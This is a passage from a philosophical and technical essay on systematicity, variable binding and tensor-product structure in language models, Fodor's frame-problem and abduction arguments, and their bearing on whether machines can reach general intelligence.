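Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models use what amount to tags to track which property belongs to which object. Given a green square and a blue circle, for example, the model adds one vector to its representations of "green" and "square" and a different one to those of "blue" and "circle", so the matching tags show which color belongs to the square. Feng and Steinhardt confirmed that the tags matter by altering the models' internal activity, and they found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model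 of the two families they examined. Because the tag is separate from what it marks, the same tag can serve for any shape and any color, much as a variable can take any value.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tracked how a small transformer learned to bind variables to values. They trained it on 450,000 programs of 17 lines each. A program might contain the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", scattered among irrelevant ones, and end with a query for the value of z. To answer 8, the network has to follow the chain back from z to q to b.

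At first the network learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number in the first or second line. This shortcut raised its accuracy to 56%, because long chains in these programs often began near the top. Much later its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

To find out how the final network worked, Wu and colleagues ran it on a program and on a copy that differed only in its starting number. They took the network's internal vector at one point in the second run, put it into the first run, and checked whether the answer switched to the new number. By repeating this at many points, they traced the number as it moved along the chain from one line to the next through the network's layers, though in four-step chains they lost track of it partway.

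A transformer keeps a running vector at each position in its input, and every layer can read from it and add to it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use these vectors as addressable memory for storing and retrieving values. One part of the vector held the number and another held the variable's name. Swapping only the part for the number changed the answer as predicted in 92% of trials, and swapping only the part for the name did so in 87%. This memory resembles the registers that Marcus had guessed exist in the brain, but nobody had built it into the network.

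When the answer was on the first line, the network still used its shortcut and copied the number directly. It traced the chain only when the shortcut would have failed. Its nearly perfect score therefore combined the results of two methods, only one of which involved following variables.

The most direct evidence on large language models comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). Smolensky, a coauthor, had proposed his tensor products as a way of designing networks. McCoy and colleagues used a version of them to test whether ordinary networks develop such representations on their own, and found them in all seven language models they examined.

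They studied one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. When they replaced its internal vectors with ones computed from a tensor-product equation, its accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task. They could also edit a single part of a representation. For the sentence "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted the vector for "clever" describing the object and added the vector for "clever" describing the subject. The model then responded as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model's behavior changed as intended about 90% of the time.

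These edits weaken Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a tensor product has no real constituents, because changing one part had exactly the effect that a symbolic description would predict.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the models had a separate, unanalyzed code for each pairing of a word and a role, the flaw that Fodor and Pylyshyn saw in Hinton's unit for John-as-agent. They fitted their equation to sentences that left out certain pairings, such as "scientist" as subject. In most cases the equation still worked for the missing pairings, which it could not have done if each pairing had its own unrelated code.

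The sentences and programs in these experiments are simple, so it is uncertain how far the findings extend to ordinary text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), a study of how language models track objects in boxes, states that its results come from single-swap tasks and may miss mechanisms that models use in natural language.

### Implementation or a third option

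If networks succeed by building variables and structured representations, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the networks implement a symbolic system, as their dilemma allowed. Whether the networks answer the systematicity challenge depends partly on where the structure comes from. In a Classical architecture, that structure is part of the design.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested networks on the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to infants, with arbitrary symbols in place of syllables. A network saw one complete example and the first two items of another, and had to supply the third. To test whether the network represented the rule, they replaced its internal code for "the third item is an A" with the code for "the third item is a B" and counted how often its answer switched to fit the other rule.

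Whether the answer switched depended mainly on the variety of the training data. It almost never switched with 200 training examples and always did with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, it switched 5% of the time when there were two rules and 95% when there were ten. The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, several features of the transformer that seem suited to handling symbols, and the rule-like code still appeared. It even appeared in a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network of the general type that Marcus had criticized.

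They also trained networks on data in which each symbol always played the same role, so a network could succeed by memorizing roles. These networks scored almost perfectly on ordinary test items but lacked the rule-like code. When the roles were reversed, the networks with a small vocabulary failed.

A strict follower of Fodor would say this confirms the objection, because the architecture permits systematicity without requiring it, and a network trained on less varied examples would have gaps. But Li and Webb offer a kind of explanation. When the data is varied enough, memorizing stops working and the network learns a general rule instead. This resembles the argument that symbolic systems are systematic "by default", except that the default here comes from the data instead of the architecture. It would explain human systematicity only if children's experience is varied in the right way,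 which these experiments do not test.

"Implementation" therefore seems to describe some of what happens inside these networks, but not all of it. The symbolic description helps explain a network's behavior because it predicts what the network will do when someone edits its representations. It does not explain why the network has those representations, or why Wu's network used a shortcut for one program and followed the chain for another. Connectionists who hoped to do without structured representations now have a weaker case, as do classicists who thought the structure had to be built in.

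### Marcus on deep learning and AGI

Marcus's argument about AGI is more practical. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten limits of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, and argued that reaching AGI would require other techniques as well. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He also co-authored the tests of o3-mini, from which Murphy and colleagues conclude that more computing power alone will not produce human-like compositional reasoning. They suggest a return to features such as variable binding and constituent structure, perhaps in a neuro-symbolic system, which combines networks with symbolic programs.

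The evidence that models can learn binding weakens the case for building these features in, since training can produce at least some of them. But it does not show that the learned features are reliable enough for an AGI, and Marcus's complaint is mostly about reliability.

Mathematics is a good test because a single wrong step can make a proof fail. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both combined neural networks with symbolic programs. AlphaProof, for example, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and used those checks during its search. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. The later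 results count against the idea that networks need a symbolic program to carry out long, exact arguments.

The computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in late 2026 are far more impressive as mathematics but harder to use as evidence in this dispute. A finished Lean proof does not show whether the system consulted Lean at every step or translated a complete argument into Lean at the end. If it consulted Lean throughout, the successful system was a hybrid, although the network used the symbolic program as a tool, much as a mathematician uses a computer. If Lean only checked the result, the network found the proof by itself.

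Even a network that works without help from symbolic systems may have needed them to learn how. Griffiths and colleagues note that developers train language models on large amounts of computer code and use symbolic programs to check the models' answers during training. Marcus could fairly call this hybrid training, but that is a weaker claim than saying that the finished machine must contain symbolic components.

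### A harder demand

Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, thinks the whole dispute has used too narrow an idea of systematicity. He distinguishes four things that "the systematicity of thought" can mean: the pattern in people's abilities that Fodor noticed; the structure of a single thought, with its recombinable parts; how well a whole body of thoughts fits together; and the ideal of making one's thoughts fit together better.

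Queloz denies that Fodor's pattern requires a language of thought. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, for whom a thought is structured because it exercises several abilities at once. Someone who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability, the concept of happiness, both times. The pattern might come from how people acquire and exercise such abilities, without any inner symbols. This alternative is coherent, but Fodor could ask what mechanism lets people apply the ability to anyone they can think of, and Evans's account does not describe one.

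Queloz also says that recent advances have made the old challenge much less difficult, citing Lake and Baroni's 2023 results among them. Critics later found failures in Lake and Baroni's network, so the studies of language models' internal structure now support his claim better than those results do.

His "hard systematicity challenge" concerns how well a whole body of thought fits together. It should be free of contradictions, its parts should support one another, and it should cover its subject without arbitrary gaps. It should also rest on general principles, and on as few as possible. These aims can conflict, since covering more cases may take more principles. A language model can be perfectly systematic in Fodor's sense and still do badly on this challenge, for example by justifying one answer with a principle that it abandons in the next.

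People fall short of this ideal too, and Queloz asks only that AI systems tend to notice and repair contradictions. Someone who saw a stick as straight in the air and bent in the water, and wasn't bothered by the difference, would not be treating the two views as views of one stick. Similarly, a model that asserted a claim and its denial, with no tendency to resolve the conflict, would hardly seem to believe either.

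The 1988 argument was about single thoughts and their variants, so this demand does not answer it. The demand matters more for AGI, because a machine that did the full range of intellectual work would have to keep a large and changing set of beliefs coherent. Fodor doubted that computation over symbols could do that, even in a system whose individual thoughts had all the structure he wanted.

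## The frame problem and abduction as arguments against machine general intelligence

Fodor's doubts about large bodies of belief go back to a technical problem in AI. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who pioneered the use of logic in AI, asked how a program could work out the effects of its actions. Murray Shanahan gives an example in *The Frame Problem*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The program has one rule for an object's color after painting and another for its position after moving. It can infer that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its color.

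One remedy is to add frame axioms, which state what each action leaves unchanged. Since most actions leave most properties alone, M actions and N properties require nearly M × N axioms. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000, nearly all of them trivial.

A better remedy is a general rule that things stay as they were unless there is reason to think otherwise. The rule has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as an object changing color when it is moved into a pot of paint. Ordinary logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can overturn old conclusions. Shanahan considers this logical frame problem "more-or-less solved".

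Philosophers used the same name for the wider problem of deciding which beliefs to reconsider when something changes. Imagine a robot that stores its beliefs as sentences and has just taken a teacup from a cupboard. It must update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the room's temperature or the teapot. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot must also update its belief about where the spoon is. A robot with few beliefs could check them all after every movement, but one that knew as much as a person would need a way to find the relevant ones.

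Many symbolic programs update only what an action directly concerns. This is fast, but the robot would forget the spoon. Telling it to consider only what is relevant doesn't help, because relevance depends on the task. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf under the cup is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress in this, because the robot must recognize its situation to know which features are relevant, but it can recognize the situation only by its relevant features.

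Fodor also questioned the idea that most facts stay the same when something happens. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on, so switching the refrigerator off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. No sensible designer would have a robot track fridgeons, but logic alone gives no reason to leave them out.

### The argument from abduction

Abduction is inference to the explanation that best fits the evidence and everything else one believes. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that anything a person knows might bear on such an inference, just as it might bear on a scientific hypothesis. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives an example in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005). A definition of art may depend on whether every human culture has had art, which may depend on the age of cave paintings, which is estimated by radiocarbon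 dating. A discovery about radioactive decay could therefore change someone's view of art.

Fodor developed the argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A symbolic operation responds only to a representation's own structure.
2. How relevant a belief is, or how much it complicates a theory, depends on what else one believes.
3. A symbolic system could take account of this by consulting everything it believes, but that would take far too long.
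4. A shortcut that consults only some beliefs must pick the right ones, which requires already knowing what is relevant.
5. Computation over symbols therefore does not explain how people judge relevance or find the best explanation.

Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This thought upsets a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, although the same symbols express it in both cases.

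The computation needed to check beliefs for consistency can grow very quickly with the number of beliefs. Suppose a system's beliefs involve n independent statements, each of which could be true or false. The crudest check goes through all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. For 100 statements, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years, and each further statement would double the time. This rules out brute force for large sets of beliefs. Cleverer methods often handle far more than 100 statements, though no known method is fast in every case.

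Fodor aimed this argument at the symbolic architecture he had defended against neural networks in 1988, though in 2000 he still called the symbolic explanation of systematicity "something like an unmitigated success". He did not expect neural networks to handle abduction any better than symbolic systems. Pinker reports that Fodor called connectionism "simply hopeless", and quotes his view that nobody had "the slightest idea" which architecture could handle abduction.

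Fodor was writing about human psychology, and he remarked that AI was generally supposed to be engineering. Even if he was right that symbolic computation does not explain how people think, a machine might judge relevance in some other way. An argument against AGI needs the further claim that no machine we could build would judge relevance well enough.

### Objections and replies

Pinker's book *How the Mind Works* was one of Fodor's main targets. In his response, Pinker objects that Fodor credits individual minds with the achievements of science. Thousands of scientists work for centuries, pool their results and discard most of their mistakes, whereas a person using common sense has a few seconds and often gets things wrong. Fodor replied that the structure of human cognition is unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker rightly calls this beside the point, since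 he was comparing one mind with a community, not modern minds with older ones.

The objection is less useful to someone who wants to build an AGI, because an AGI is supposed to do the full range of intellectual work, including science. But if people do science together, machines could too, with many copies proposing explanations and criticizing one another's work.

Another reply to Fodor appeals to bounded rationality, the idea that a reasoner with limited time can use rules of thumb that usually work. Fodor answers that this leaves open where to set the bound. In his example, someone who can't decide whether to invest in potatoes might follow Jones's advice, but how far to trust Jones depends on what the investor knows about him and about the market. Pinker responds that real investors are not very reliable and often follow a brother-in-law or a confident stranger. The cognitive scientists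 Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields similarly object that Fodor's use of the frame problem is tied to an ideal of perfect rationality.

Fodor is right that something has to select the shortcut, but the reasoner doesn't have to do it by further reasoning. Evolution or training can select a habit of attention because it worked in the past, which stops the regress. However, the habit may fail in a situation unlike those that shaped it.

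Pinker also describes constraint satisfaction networks, which reach a global result through local steps. Each unit represents a possible fact and has a confidence level. Units for compatible facts raise each other's levels, units for conflicting facts lower them, and the network runs until the levels settle. Pinker's example is a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in two ways. No unit processes the whole drawing, but the network settles on one consistent cube. A network for beliefs could work similarly, although someone or something would have to set the connections between the beliefs. Pinker concedes that current models of this kind have many shortcomings, but objects that Fodor claimed to have found an obstacle in principle without considering such models.

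Ludwig and Schneider (2008) argue in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* that Fodor's argument defeats itself. He defined a belief's simplicity as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory it is added to. He then assumed that if simplicity were a fixed property of the belief, the belief would have to complicate every theory by the same amount. But a fixed property can have different effects in different settings, just as a key with a fixed shape opens one lock and not another. Likewise, a rule that combines the symbols for "no wind tomorrow" with a sailing plan can produce a problem, while the same symbols make no difference to a driving plan.

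Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, disputes both the claim that computation is local and the claim that thought is global. Whether a shape works as a symbol depends on the system that contains it, so even a simple computation depends on more than the symbol's own parts. Good reasoning ought to favor simple theories, but that does not show that people's reasoning actually responds to the overall simplicity of their beliefs.

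These objections defeat the claim that symbolic computation cannot respond to context, but they do not explain how a system with millions of beliefs would find the relevant ones to combine. Schneider's *Yes, It Does* treats this relevance problem separately from the problem about simplicity. The relevance problem is the more serious of the two for AGI.

### Recent arguments against AI

The computer scientist Erik Larson's central argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is that general intelligence requires abduction, which nobody knows how to program, and that machine learning only generalizes from examples. The book appeared before ChatGPT, and its objection about programming is weaker against systems that acquire their abilities through training.

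*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak abduction, which proposes a plausible explanation, from strong abduction, which picks the best one. In its example, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilled cup of coffee. A language model outputs two explanations, that he slipped on the coffee or that he fainted while holding it, and rates slipping as plausible. Floridi and colleagues think the model only reproduces the way people write explanations. It has learned which words tend to follow which, and it cannot check what happened to Bob. It also tends to give an explanation when the correct response is that the cause is unknown.

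Floridi and colleagues' point about checking is well supported, since a model that answers from its training alone has no access to Bob's kitchen. But a model with tools can search for evidence or run a test. They regard such tools as additions, and take the need for them as proof that the model itself could not check. That may be true of the model, but an AGI could be the whole system, including its tools.

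Floridi and colleagues' claim that no abduction takes place inside the model is harder to support. The model's task is to predict the next word, but that does not establish how the network does it. Networks trained on this task have developed structured representations that nobody built in. Floridi and colleagues also attribute successes to similar examples in the training data. This is sometimes correct, but without a test that distinguishes abduction from reliance on such examples, no success could count against their view. They do not cite Fodor, whose worry was about handling a whole body of belief, and they rely more on the models' lack of understanding and contact with the world.

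In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues proved that, on standard assumptions about computation, no practical method can take examples of behavior and always find a program that even roughly reproduces it. The proof covers a very wide range of possible behavior, including patterns with no regularities that would make learning easier. Human behavior is full of regularities, so to show that no practical method can learn to reproduce it, one would have to prove that it is among the hard cases.

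Johannes Jaeger, John Vervaeke and colleagues argued in 2024 that judging relevance is not computation. They said that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, and that a living thing must first turn its messy situation into one. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws on Vervaeke's work but is more favorable to language models. He argues that values act as filters that direct attention to what matters. Evolution gave people such filters, he says, and language models have sidestepped the frame problem by absorbing many of them from human writing.

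Heylighen then uses the frame problem to argue against the fear that a superintelligent AI might pursue one goal, such as making paperclips, at humanity's expense. A machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would have too many possibilities to examine. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

The size of that number proves little, because chess programs also face far more possibilities than they can examine. By Heylighen's own estimate, a chess player faces about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves, yet programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s while examining only a tiny fraction of them. If a language model can learn which steps are plausible, a machine with a single goal could use the same knowledge to pursue that goal. The argument works against a machine that has to examine every possibility, but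 there is no need to build such a machine.

### What attention solves

Heylighen credits much of the language models' success to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other positions in a text. For each item, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each item it might draw on, another list called a key. Comparing the query with a key gives a score s. The network turns the scores into weights:

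wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Scores of 4, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The network then combines information from all the items in these proportions. If a text includes the facts that a spoon is in a cup and that a robot has put the cup on the table, the network can give these facts a large weight when it predicts where the spoon is.

The consistency check involves 2ⁿ combinations, but comparing every item with every other takes only about n² comparisons. For a text of 100,000 items, that is ten billion comparisons each time the network applies attention, which is a lot of computation but feasible. The network can therefore consider everything in its context, meaning the text in front of it. Its representation of "no wind tomorrow" can also differ depending on whether the preceding text is about sailing or driving, so Fodor's premise about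 context does not apply to it. The network needs no further reasoning to determine what to look for, because training has already shaped its queries and keys.

Attention does not solve the whole problem. Weighing pairs of items is much less than judging which of two theories is simpler overall, although many layers of attention may be able to do more. The context also contains only some of the information that could matter. The model can use what it learned in training without searching through it, but it still has to select which document to open or which experiment to run. The attention formula never gives an item a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant material always has some influence, however slight.

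### Tests of relevance and explanation

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test large language models directly on the frame problem. The models acted as a city guide for someone going to the library. They received ten facts, including a building close to collapse, train delays and mimosa in bloom, and had to say which ones affected the route. Then the path near a café closed and the visitor asked to go on by train to a museum, so the train delays, which might not have mattered before, became relevant.

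Oka tested 13 models, counting two versions of one model separately, and scored each answer out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models scored between 0 and 28.

The ranking is plausible, but the test is weak evidence about Fodor's problem. It used one scenario, with five attempts per model, and some small models gave the same answer every time. GPT-4o graded the answers, although it was one of the models tested, and Oka did not compare its grades with human ones. Most importantly, the prompt listed all ten facts, so a model could consider them all. Fodor's problem arises when there are far too many facts to consider and nobody has listed them.

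Language models have sometimes failed to ignore irrelevant facts even when given only a few facts to consider. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. One problem asked how many kiwis a man had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models tested. These models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

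Agents that work on large computer programs face something closer to the robot's problem. A program may have thousands of files, and a bug report seldom identifies the ones that matter. Coding agents now often find those files, which counts against the view that machines can handle relevance only when someone has narrowed down the options. However, an agent can run the program to check whether its fix worked. In much of life and science there is no such quick check, so a wrong guess about what matters can go unnoticed for a long time.

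AI's recent successes in mathematics are a weak test of abduction for a related reason. New facts can change which explanation of the evidence is best, but they can't make a valid proof invalid. In a well-defined calculation, the person who set the problem has already decided which facts matter. Finding a proof requires a sense of relevance, since the key idea may come from a distant field, but the question is still fixed and a computer can check the answer.

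Choosing among scientific hypotheses is a better test. Floridi and colleagues report that language models often do nearly as well as people at picking the better explanation of events in a short story, but the models are given the explanations to choose from, which isn't the case in open-ended research. Heylighen cites early findings by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power.

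One would expect this if judging relevance were the hardest part of research, but it doesn't show that relevance was the difficulty, let alone that the barrier is permanent. An agent may choose a poor hypothesis because it overlooked something important, or choose a good one and run the experiment badly, and a score for the whole project doesn't show which happened.
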